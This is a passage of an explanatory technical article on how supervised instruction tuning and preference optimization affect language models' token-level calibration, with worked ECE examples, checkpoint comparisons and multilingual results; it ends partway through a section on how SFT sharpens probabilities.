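# Calibration after supervised instruction tuning and after preference optimization

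## What is token-level calibration, and what are the stages of post-training?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretrained models are often close to calibrated, but the chat models that developers make by training them further often are not, and usually give their answers too much probability. This further training is called post-training and has several steps. Most chat models go through supervised instruction tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and then preference optimization, in which it learns to produce the kind of response that judges preferred.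 Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which of these steps harms calibration.

The idea of calibration is older than language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster, after work by Dawid from 1982: for every probability *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days for which the forecast was *t*. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, put the same demand in symbols. If *y* is the true answer, *y′* the model's answer and *p′* its confidence in that answer, perfect calibration means

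$$P(y' = y \mid p' = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Forecasts can be calibrated under this definition without being good. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but unhelpful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that always assigns 25% to each option on a four-option test. It has no calibration error but gets only a quarter of the questions right.

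### Reading a confidence from a model

The usual test bed is the multiple-choice question, because there the whole answer fits in one token. MMLU, a benchmark of such questions in 57 school and professional subjects, recurs throughout this literature. The prompt holds the question and four options lettered A to D, and it stops where the answer letter should come. The experimenter reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters at that position and divides each by their sum. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, where π(*j* | *x*) is the model's probability of letter *j* after prompt *x*, the confidence in option *j* is

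$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07 to the answer letters A, B, C and D, and the remaining 0.30 goes to other tokens, such as the opening word of a sentence. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.70, gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 0.6. This confidence doesn't show how much probability went to other tokens, which can differ a good deal between a pretrained model and a chat model.

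In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when they answered with a letter, but calibration was poorer when they had to write out the chosen answer in full. The researchers had expected problems with answers that can be worded in many ways, because the model's probability is spread over wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president."

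The same difficulty arises with any answer longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.68. This is the probability of one exact string, so it may be low only because the same answer can be phrased in other ways. Researchers deal with this in different ways. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) compares the probabilities of a fixed list of candidates, either the options of a multiple-choice question or passages from the text that must supply the answer. Zhu and colleagues, testing factual recall on Wikipedia text, look only at the first token of a name, reasoning that a model that gets the first token right will probably get the rest. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50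 answers to the same question from the model's unaltered probabilities, group them by meaning, mostly using another language model, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence.

All of these are forms of token-level confidence, or closely related to it, because they are based on the probabilities from which the model generates its text. Verbalized confidence is instead a figure the model writes in its answer. For example, Kadavath and colleagues experimented with training a model to answer a question about its confidence with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The written figure is itself generated text and may not match the underlying probabilities. A model could write "60%" before an answer to which it assigns a probability of 0.95. The dispute over post-training discussed here is about the probabilities.

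### Putting a number on miscalibration

The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

with *N* answers in *M* bins, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| the number of answers in bin *m*.

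Suppose a model answers 100 test questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 (60%) right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. If further training raises every confidence to 0.95 without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 72%. All the answers now fall in one bin, and ECE rises to 0.95 − 0.72 = 0.23. This is roughly what people mean when they say post-training damages calibration.

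In both cases the model is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and the amount of overconfidence equals the ECE. The two amounts can differ. If the model had got 30 of the 40 less confident answers right, its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 0.78, so it would show no overconfidence overall. ECE would still be 0.12, because too much confidence in one bin does not cancel too little in the other. They would cancel if there were only one bin. Studies also choose bins differently. Zhu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

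ECE in this form measures calibration only for the option the model chose. Classwise calibration error, also known as static calibration error, covers every option. For example, when the model gives option C a probability of 0.2, C should be the right answer a fifth of the time. Scoring every option tends to give smaller values, and Kadavath and colleagues note that their ECE was larger because they scored only the top choice.

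A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, without averaging the bins. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. Zhu and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so an outlying point may rest on only a few.

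Finally, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. The table adds a third case to the worked example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.72.

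| Confidence on 100 questions (72 right in each case) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 questions, 0.6 on 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 |
| 0.95 on all | 0.23 | 0.255 |
| 0.72 on all | 0 | 0.202 |

The constant model has the best ECE of the three, but its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the model whose confidence partly reflected which questions were hard.

### Why pretraining yields calibrated probabilities, and where the argument stops

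A base model, meaning a model after pretraining only, has learned by minimizing log loss, or cross-entropy. For each token in the training text the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Consider all the places where the model gives some continuation a probability *q*, and suppose that the continuation really occurs in a fraction *r* of them. Lumping every other continuation together, the average loss at those places is

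$$-r\log q - (1-r)\log(1-q),$$

and setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *q* = *r*. The loss is lowest when the probability equals the frequency. At a confidence of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.6 it is 0.696 (in natural logarithms); lowering the confidence to 0.6 brings it down to 0.673. Miscalibration thus leaves a gain on the table that a very simple correction would collect.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A model is perfectly calibrated on a given distribution of questions exactly when no remapping of its confidences, such as slightly lowering every confidence of 0.7, would reduce its log loss on that distribution. Applying this to real models requires assuming that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which they call plausible but have only partial proofs for. For long answers, the model must also be able, in effect,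 to predict how likely it is to end up at a given answer before it starts writing. With a single answer letter, this condition is met automatically because the next-token probabilities are the prediction. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They scale up or down the probability of everything the model rates above some threshold, and show that unless the model's own outputs pass the threshold as often as real text does, some rescaling lowers the loss. They note that agreement at one threshold is a weaker property than a low ECE.

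Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on predicting tokens in the Pile, the models' training corpus. Expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 at every size. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly early in training, and then ECE stayed low while accuracy kept rising. So a model can be well calibrated on the kind of text it was trained on without being very accurate.

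The argument doesn't guarantee calibration on other text. Calibration depends on both the model and the distribution, so a model could be calibrated on average over the web while being overconfident about trivia and underconfident about something else. Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume, in a footnote, that each test set resembles a reasonably large slice of the pretraining text. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced only the last option of MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped, calibration on that option became much worse, and even their largest model was biased against choosing it. They also added a component to the model and trained it with the same kind of log loss to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, this component was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code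 and story completion.

A model's own output can also differ from the text it was trained on. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies the uncertainty per token in generated text, which in a calibrated model would match the model's log loss on human writing. This uncertainty rises as the generated text grows longer, and the paper found that across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger models accumulate error at about the same rate as smaller ones. Another limit is that log loss measures agreement with what people wrote, so a corpus that often repeats a misconception will make that misconception probable.

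### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions. Supervised instruction tuning changes this by training the model on pairs of instructions and example responses. For an instruction *x* and a response with tokens *y*₁ to *y<sub>N</sub>*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

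where θ stands for the model's parameters and *y*<sub><*i*</sub> for the part of the response before token *i*. This is the log loss of pretraining on different text, and on very much less of it. Alpaca, one of the instruction sets that Zhu and colleagues used, has 52,000 pairs, which a GPT-3 model generated from 175 seed tasks written by people.

Preference optimization usually comes next. It uses comparisons in which a person or another language model judges which of several responses to a prompt is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then train the chat model to produce responses that score higher, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both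 methods train the model to favor preferred responses rather than to minimize log loss on the next token. Some developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing the result of a math problem with the known solution.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that models trained with log loss, including SFT models, will be calibrated. They see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though their theory does not rule it out. The theory alone therefore gives some reason to suspect the preference stage when a model is miscalibrated, but its prediction for SFT covers only questions like those in the SFT data. It does not extend to unseen tasks, meaning tasks, domains or languages that the post-training data did not target, such as MMLU questions put to a model tuned on general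 requests for help. Most of what people ask a chat model is unseen to some degree, and for those questions SFT's log loss gives no more reason to expect calibration than pretraining's log loss did for text unlike the pretraining data.

### The GPT-4 observation

The first signs of miscalibration came from the preference stage. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment on an RLHF version of their models. The model's calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single adjustment to the spread of its probabilities removed most of the error.

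OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. It contains two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU, with the model's probabilities for each of the letters A to D sorted into bins. GPT-4 was close to the diagonal before post-training and well off it afterwards, and OpenAI wrote that post-training had hurt calibration significantly. On the multiple-choice questions of a separate set of exams, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

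OpenAI did not say which part of post-training was responsible for the difference between the two plots, and it withheld the details of its training method, citing competition and safety. Its report describes the model as fine-tuned with RLHF and, in a passage on safety, also mentions additional SFT data, so the model went through both supervised training and reinforcement learning between the two plots. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, and Xiao and colleagues cite them as an observation about RLHF, although OpenAI labeled them only "pre-trained" and "post-trained". Reinforcement learning may be responsible, but the plots can't show this because they don't separate its effect from that of supervised training, and OpenAI released no checkpoint from between the two stages that others could test.

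## How can the effect of one training stage be isolated?

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and a finished chat model, usually with "Instruct" in its name, so anyone can put the same questions to both, as OpenAI did with its two versions of GPT-4. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five such pairs from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families on 22,267 short factual questions, using the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ECE was 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the Instruct model. The paper's breakdown by question set gives higher values for the Instruct model, 0.338 and 0.388, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is large either way.

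As with GPT-4, this comparison cannot show which stage worsened calibration, because an Instruct version has usually been through both SFT and preference optimization, and sometimes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Separating their effects requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from between the stages. A checkpoint ladder is a series of released models from one lineage, one after each training stage.

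### The two differences

With a ladder of three models, the effect of each stage is a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{SFT}} = \text{ECE}(\text{SFT}) - \text{ECE}(\text{base})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \text{ECE}(\text{after preference optimization}) - \text{ECE}(\text{SFT})$$

In an invented example, ECE is 0.04 for the base model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.19 after preference optimization. SFT added 0.08 and preference optimization added 0.07, so each caused about half of the increase. Someone who compared only the base and final models would see a rise of 0.15 whether the SFT model's ECE was 0.05, 0.12 or 0.18. Someone who compared only the SFT and final models would see a rise of 0.07 and could easily blame preference optimization for all of the miscalibration.

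ECE has no sign, so it can miss a change in calibration. If SFT turns a model that is underconfident by 0.05 into one that is overconfident by 0.05, ECE stays the same although average confidence has risen by 0.10 relative to accuracy. Recording average confidence and accuracy at every step of the ladder reveals such changes. The questions and bins must also stay the same. Xiao and colleagues, who used ten bins, cite work showing that ECE estimated from bins can be substantially biased, so a difference of 0.01 between two models may mean little. The prompt matters too, because the markers placed around a user's message for a chat model can change its confidence.

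### What a ladder leaves unsettled

Even a careful measurement of the two differences leaves several explanations open, because nobody designed the released ladders as calibration experiments.

**Order.** Developers apply preference optimization after SFT, so Δ<sub>pref</sub> is its effect on a model that SFT has already changed. The effect on a base model might be quite different. Running DPO directly on the base model would test this, giving four models to compare: base, SFT only, DPO only, and both. Suppose that in the invented example the DPO-only model had an ECE of 0.06. DPO would then add 0.02 to the base model's ECE but 0.07 to the SFT model's. The extra 0.05 would come from combining the two stages, so attributing it to either one alone would be misleading.

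In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained these combinations while building a chat model based on Mistral 7B. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The DPO-only model scored 4.76, the SFT-only model 6.64, and the model with one pass of each 7.00. The DPO-only model had not learned the chat template and kept printing the template's markers after a sensible answer. The researchers concluded that SFT is a required step before DPO.

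That conclusion is about chat quality, and the paper gives no calibration figures for these models. A model that fails to end its responses is a poor assistant, but its calibration can still be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. The comparison would have one flaw, which is that DPO's loss depends on how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of its starting model, so a run from the base model differs from the usual run in its reference point as well as its starting point.

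The stages also differ in their data and training length, as well as their loss functions. Tunstall and colleagues gave the final Zephyr model one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a collection generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then gave it three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

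| Zephyr's training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 dialogues | about 64,000 preference pairs |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |

Given these settings, DPO took about 6,000 updates. SFT took about 400 if each dialogue counts as one training sequence, but the team packed the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the actual number may differ. Each SFT update could be much larger than a DPO update, since the peak learning rate was forty times higher. If ECE is higher for Zephyr than for the SFT model, the cause could be the preference loss, the new prompts, the new responses or more training.

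Extra SFT on the same material would help separate the effect of the preference loss from that of further training. Tunstall and colleagues trained such a model by giving the SFT model a second epoch of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses. Its MT-Bench score fell slightly to 6.19, and again they did not measure calibration. If this model were as overconfident as the one given an epoch of DPO, the preference loss would not be needed to explain the rise in overconfidence. If only the DPO model became overconfident, the use of rejected responses would be a much more likely cause. A strict test would also match the number and size of the updates, which the paper's usual SFT and DPO settings do not.

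The length of a stage also matters. Tunstall and colleagues found that their model fitted its training pairs perfectly after one epoch of DPO, but they continued to three epochs because that gave the best chat scores. The DPO stage of a released model may therefore run well after the model has stopped learning anything new about the pairs. Measuring calibration at several checkpoints within the stage would show whether the damage comes early or late.

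**Accuracy.** A model can become overconfident without becoming more confident, if it starts getting more answers wrong. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is just average confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}.$$

When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a Mistral 7B model for ten epochs, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the formula applies, 0.047 of the 0.128 rise in ECE came from lost accuracy and 0.081 from higher confidence. In their comparison of base and Instruct models, it is harder to tell how much of Llama 3.1's ECE comes from changed answers. Its accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training in the main results, but the separate figures for the two question sets work out to a rise from about 39% to 51%.

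One can control for changes in accuracy without a new training run by comparing the two checkpoints only on questions where both give the same answer. Their accuracy on those questions is identical, so it can't explain any change in average confidence. However, these are likely to be the easier questions, and a model's overconfidence may be larger on hard ones.

**The ceiling.** Confidence can't go above 1. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, all the answers fall into one bin and

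$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

This is also the highest ECE possible for a model with that accuracy that is overconfident at every level. In another invented example, such a model gets 60% of its answers right, and SFT has raised its average confidence to 0.97. Its ECE is 0.37, and the maximum is 0.40. If preference optimization then raises the confidence of every answer to 0.999, ECE rises by only about 0.03. If it also improves accuracy to 64%, ECE falls to about 0.36. Preference optimization then looks harmless or even beneficial, although the odds implied by the model's confidence have risen from about 32 to 1 to 999 to 1.

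The ceiling makes the later stage look less harmful, because the earlier stage has already done most of the damage that can be measured. Finding that SFT does nearly all the damage across successive checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that preference optimization is safe for calibration, unless the SFT model is still well below the ceiling. Running DPO from the base model, or from an SFT run stopped early, would help here too.

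Another option is a measure with no upper limit, such as the logit margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest raw token scores before the model turns them into probabilities. If nearly all the remaining probability is on one other answer, going from a confidence of 0.97 to 0.999 raises the margin from about 3.5 to 6.9. Huang and colleagues report this margin for the first token of the answer, along with first-token entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are at that position. A growing margin shows a change that ECE can miss, but it doesn't prove that calibration has become worse, since the model may also be right more often.

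### Which ladders exist

Only a few model lineages have public checkpoints from each training stage. The main ones are Zephyr, from the company Hugging Face, and Tulu and OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The Tulu models start from Meta's Llama base models, while the institute pretrained the OLMo models itself.

| Lineage | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
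| Zephyr | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | mistral-7b-sft-beta | zephyr-7b-beta | none |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 2 | SFT version | DPO version | none |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | OLMo 2 7B | SFT version | OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO | Instruct version |

According to Huang and colleagues, the SFT stage of Tulu 3 used a mix of 940,000 examples, nearly five times as many as Zephyr's. The Allen Institute also designed Tulu 3 for more than chat, including mathematics, so a math benchmark is not an unseen task for it, though it might be for Zephyr.

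Open training data lets researchers check whether test questions appeared in training. Huang and colleagues compared their test questions with the 3,000 preference pairs from their DPO experiments and found one overlapping question. OLMo's pretraining data is public too, unlike that of the others, so researchers can also search it for test questions.

Meta's own Llama chat models are much less useful for this purpose. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for using a Tulu model instead of the official Llama 3.1 8B. The official model has no clearly separate versions for SFT and preference alignment, and it was already decently calibrated in their multiple-choice tests. They chose all four of their models partly because these were poorly calibrated, which is sensible for a paper about repairing calibration but means their results can't show how often preference optimization harms it.

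A checkpoint's name doesn't always identify its training. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses an SFT model called zephyr-7b-sft-full, trained on the same UltraChat selection, and notes that many versions exist under that name. The researchers had to choose the version whose MT-Bench scores matched those in an earlier paper, and identified it by its commit ID, the code for one saved version. If a study takes its SFT model from one training run and its DPO model from another, the difference between the models will include any difference between the runs.

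Xiao and colleagues describe their Tulu 3 model as aligned with DPO, but they link to the download page that Huang and colleagues list for the final model, which had also gone through RLVR. If they tested the model at that link, the ECE they report for DPO also reflects the effect of RLVR. The Mistral model that Xiao and colleagues used is a DPO version from a Princeton group, not Zephyr, so neither model can replace the other in a comparison of successive training stages.

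### Was Vicuna trained with preferences?

The most important labeling question is whether Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model from the research group LMSYS, was trained with RLHF. Xiao and colleagues list it as their only RLHF-aligned model and label its results that way, but the paper's appendix describes only fine-tuning from Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT.

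LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* is consistent with the appendix. It gives the method as "supervised instruction fine-tuning" on those conversations and refers readers to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) for details. That paper describes three epochs of training at a learning rate of 0.00002, with no reward model or preference stage. It covers Vicuna models built on the original LLaMA, so it is not direct evidence about v1.5, but nothing suggests that LMSYS added a preference stage when it moved to Llama 2. Tunstall and colleagues also classify an earlier, larger Vicuna as trained only with SFT.

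The same paper does describe a Vicuna trained on human preferences, but to judge answers rather than to write preferred ones. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. It learned to predict whether people would prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call it a tie. Xiao and colleagues did not test this version.

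Vicuna-7B-v1.5 is almost certainly a purely supervised model, so its results belong with the evidence about SFT. Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.142 for it on a mix of general, medical and science questions, compared with 0.156 to 0.201 for their three DPO-trained models. A model can evidently be badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions without any preference optimization of its own. However, Xiao and colleagues give no ECE for the Llama 2 base model on the same questions, so Δ<sub>SFT</sub> for Vicuna is unknown. The gap between Vicuna and the other three models does not measure the effect of DPO either, because Vicuna has a different base model and is far less accurate (43%, against 62% to 63%).

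Vicuna is also hard to call purely supervised, because its ShareGPT training conversations were with ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF. Zephyr's SFT stage has the same problem, since its dialogues came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. If preference optimization made ChatGPT's wording more uniform and assertive, a model trained with ordinary log loss on its answers could pick up some of that without seeing a preference pair. Running the same SFT on responses written by people would show how much of the effect comes from supervised training and how much from the model that wrote the examples.

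## Does supervised instruction tuning alone harm calibration on unseen tasks?

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They tuned LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first Llama release, separately on Alpaca, whose responses came from a language model, and on OpenAssistant Conversations, whose responses thousands of volunteers wrote. They measured calibration after every epoch. From OpenAssistant they kept only the English single-turn exchanges, about 11,000 pairs, and they sampled the two datasets to the same size. At their batch size of 128, 11,000 pairs take about 86 updates per epoch, so three epochs take about 260 updates.

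They tested each model on three tasks. The first was predicting the next token at a random point in a passage from the Pile, and the second was predicting the first token of a name in T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia texts with marked entities. Each of these used 100,000 samples. The third was MMLU, with five solved questions in the prompt. A short instruction, such as "Finish this sentence:", came before each task.

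SFT generally raised ECE on all three tests. Full fine-tuning (updating every weight) on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and fine-tuning on OpenAssistant harmed it less. Calibration worsened with more epochs in almost every run. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so most of the increase in ECE must have come from higher confidence rather than fewer correct answers. The paper shows the ECE results in bar charts without printed values, so the direction of the change is clear but its size is not.

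MMLU was a partial exception. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA, but its ECE rose quickly in the second and third. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had first become better at following the instructions in the test. Alternatively, the base model may have been slightly underconfident, so that a little sharpening brought its confidence closer to its accuracy and more made it overconfident. ECE alone can't distinguish these explanations. A study that stopped after one epoch could have concluded that SFT improves calibration.

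### Newer models, with numbers

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, give the missing figures for three later base models: Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran SFT on each model, with no preference stage, separately on Alpaca, OpenHermes (a large set of synthetic instructions) and a dataset they call Tulu3Mixture. One of their two benchmarks, GlobalMMLU, contains about 14,000 MMLU questions in each of 42 languages. On the English version, ECE rose in all nine runs.

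| ECE on English GlobalMMLU | Base | Alpaca | OpenHermes | Tulu3Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.311 | 0.174 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.234 | 0.071 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.092 |

These differences are Δ<sub>SFT</sub>, and even the smallest (Mistral with OpenHermes) is more than twice the base model's ECE. Lost accuracy explains very little of the rise in ECE. Llama got 60.3% of the questions right before tuning and 61.1% after tuning on Alpaca. Gemma's accuracy improved from 46.1% to 52.9% with OpenHermes, but its ECE still rose almost tenfold. Only Mistral with Alpaca lost accuracy, and its drop of 3.2 percentage points is small next to its 0.21 rise in ECE.

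*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, used the same three datasets and nearly the same models (Llama 3 instead of 3.1). After ordinary SFT, ECE on MMLU was between 0.038 and 0.134 for Mistral and Llama, and between 0.341 and 0.353 for Gemma. With Gemma's accuracy at about 53%, an ECE of 0.34 implies an average confidence near 0.87 if the model was overconfident throughout. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ECE after SFT ranged from 0.041 to 0.162. The paper's table doesn't include the base models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the miscalibration SFT added. In the Alpaca runs, the HellaSwag figures for Gemma and Mistral are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably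 a copying error.

The two papers report quite different ECEs for some combinations of model and tuning dataset that should match. Gemma tuned on Tulu3Mixture has an ECE of 0.341 on MMLU in the earlier paper and 0.174 on the English questions in the later one, while Mistral tuned on Alpaca rises from 0.134 to 0.234. The learning rates tried differed slightly between the papers, and the prompts may have too. A gap of 0.1 between two SFT datasets in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one is worse than the other. The evidence that SFT raises ECE on English questions is much stronger.

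Both papers also use reliability diagrams to compare open models with their "instruction-tuned" versions, which are visibly more overconfident. Those versions may have been through preference optimization too, so the papers' own SFT runs are better evidence.

### Languages that the tuning data did not cover

Exams in Bengali or Yoruba are a harder test of how SFT in English affects unseen tasks than English exams, which resemble the tuning data in language and style. They also allow a cleaner test, because tuning in English is unlikely to teach a model many new facts in Yoruba. The table gives the averages that Huang, Lu and colleagues report over all 42 languages. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the four options. The values must be in bits, since they exceed the maximum possible with natural logarithms, so a model that gives every option 25% has an entropy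 of 2. The last column is for runs with label smoothing, a change to the SFT loss explained below.

| Model | SFT data | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 32.6% | 1.787 | 0.051 | |
| | Alpaca | 37.0% | 1.111 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.949 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 35.9% | 1.247 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 35.4% | 1.855 | 0.041 | |
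| | Alpaca | 34.8% | 1.251 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 1.561 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 39.1% | 1.467 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 43.1% | 1.593 | 0.023 | |
| | Alpaca | 44.0% | 1.142 | 0.162 | 0.131 |
| | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 1.345 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 44.0% | 1.363 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

The pattern is clearest in Llama. Each dataset improved its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while entropy fell by 0.23 to 0.45 bits and ECE at least tripled. The pattern is starker in some individual languages. Mistral got 27.7% of the Bengali questions right before tuning, barely better than guessing, and 27.8% after SFT on Alpaca. It still became much more confident in its answers, as its entropy fell from 1.92 to 1.21 bits, and its ECE rose from 0.070 to 0.310.

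The researchers' tables don't quite support their conclusion that tuning worsens calibration in every language, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. In Yoruba, which they say is absent from that data, SFT on Alpaca roughly doubled ECE for all three models. But OpenHermes hardly changed it for Llama (0.052 to 0.054) and slightly lowered it for Mistral (0.069 to 0.064), and Tulu3Mixture lowered it more for Mistral, to 0.056. Both datasets also reduced Mistral's ECE in Bengali. This is partly because accuracy improved, from 26.5% to 31.3% in Yoruba with Tulu3Mixture, so higher confidence was more justified.

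Entropy was more consistent, falling in all nine runs in English, in Bengali and in Yoruba, including those where ECE fell. SFT seems to concentrate the probabilities whether or not the model has learned anything useful about the task. Whether that harms calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy also rises and how well calibrated the model was before tuning.

The second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, has 29 languages, about 12,000 questions in each, and up to ten options per question. Its results are less reliable because the paper's averages don't match its tables for individual languages. Gemma's average entropy before tuning is 1.361, for example, but its entropy is above 3 in English, French, Arabic and Japanese. The individual tables also show that Llama was badly calibrated on this benchmark before any tuning, with an ECE of 0.238 in English. SFT on Alpaca raised that to 0.408, while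 SFT on Tulu3Mixture left it at 0.239. In Bengali, Tulu3Mixture reduced Llama's ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. So SFT can reduce miscalibration when the base model is poorly calibrated on a task, though there is no sign of this in the Alpaca runs with Llama.

### How SFT could sharpen probabilities

SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, which rewards calibrated probabilities on the training text. The difference in calibration must therefore come from the data, the number of passes through it, or the shift from the tuning data to other tasks. Explanations of all three kinds exist, and experiments support some better than others.

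One way supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can harm calibration is through repeated training on the same responses. At each position in a response, the loss uses a one-hot target, with probability 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others. The derivative of −log *p* with respect to the recorded token's logit is *p* − 1, so every update pushes that logit up, however high it already is. This does little harm in pretraining, because the model sees an enormous number of similar contexts with different continuations, and the pushes balance out at the true frequency. An SFT dataset typically has one response per prompt and is small enough for the model to go through it several times, so the pushes may not balance out.

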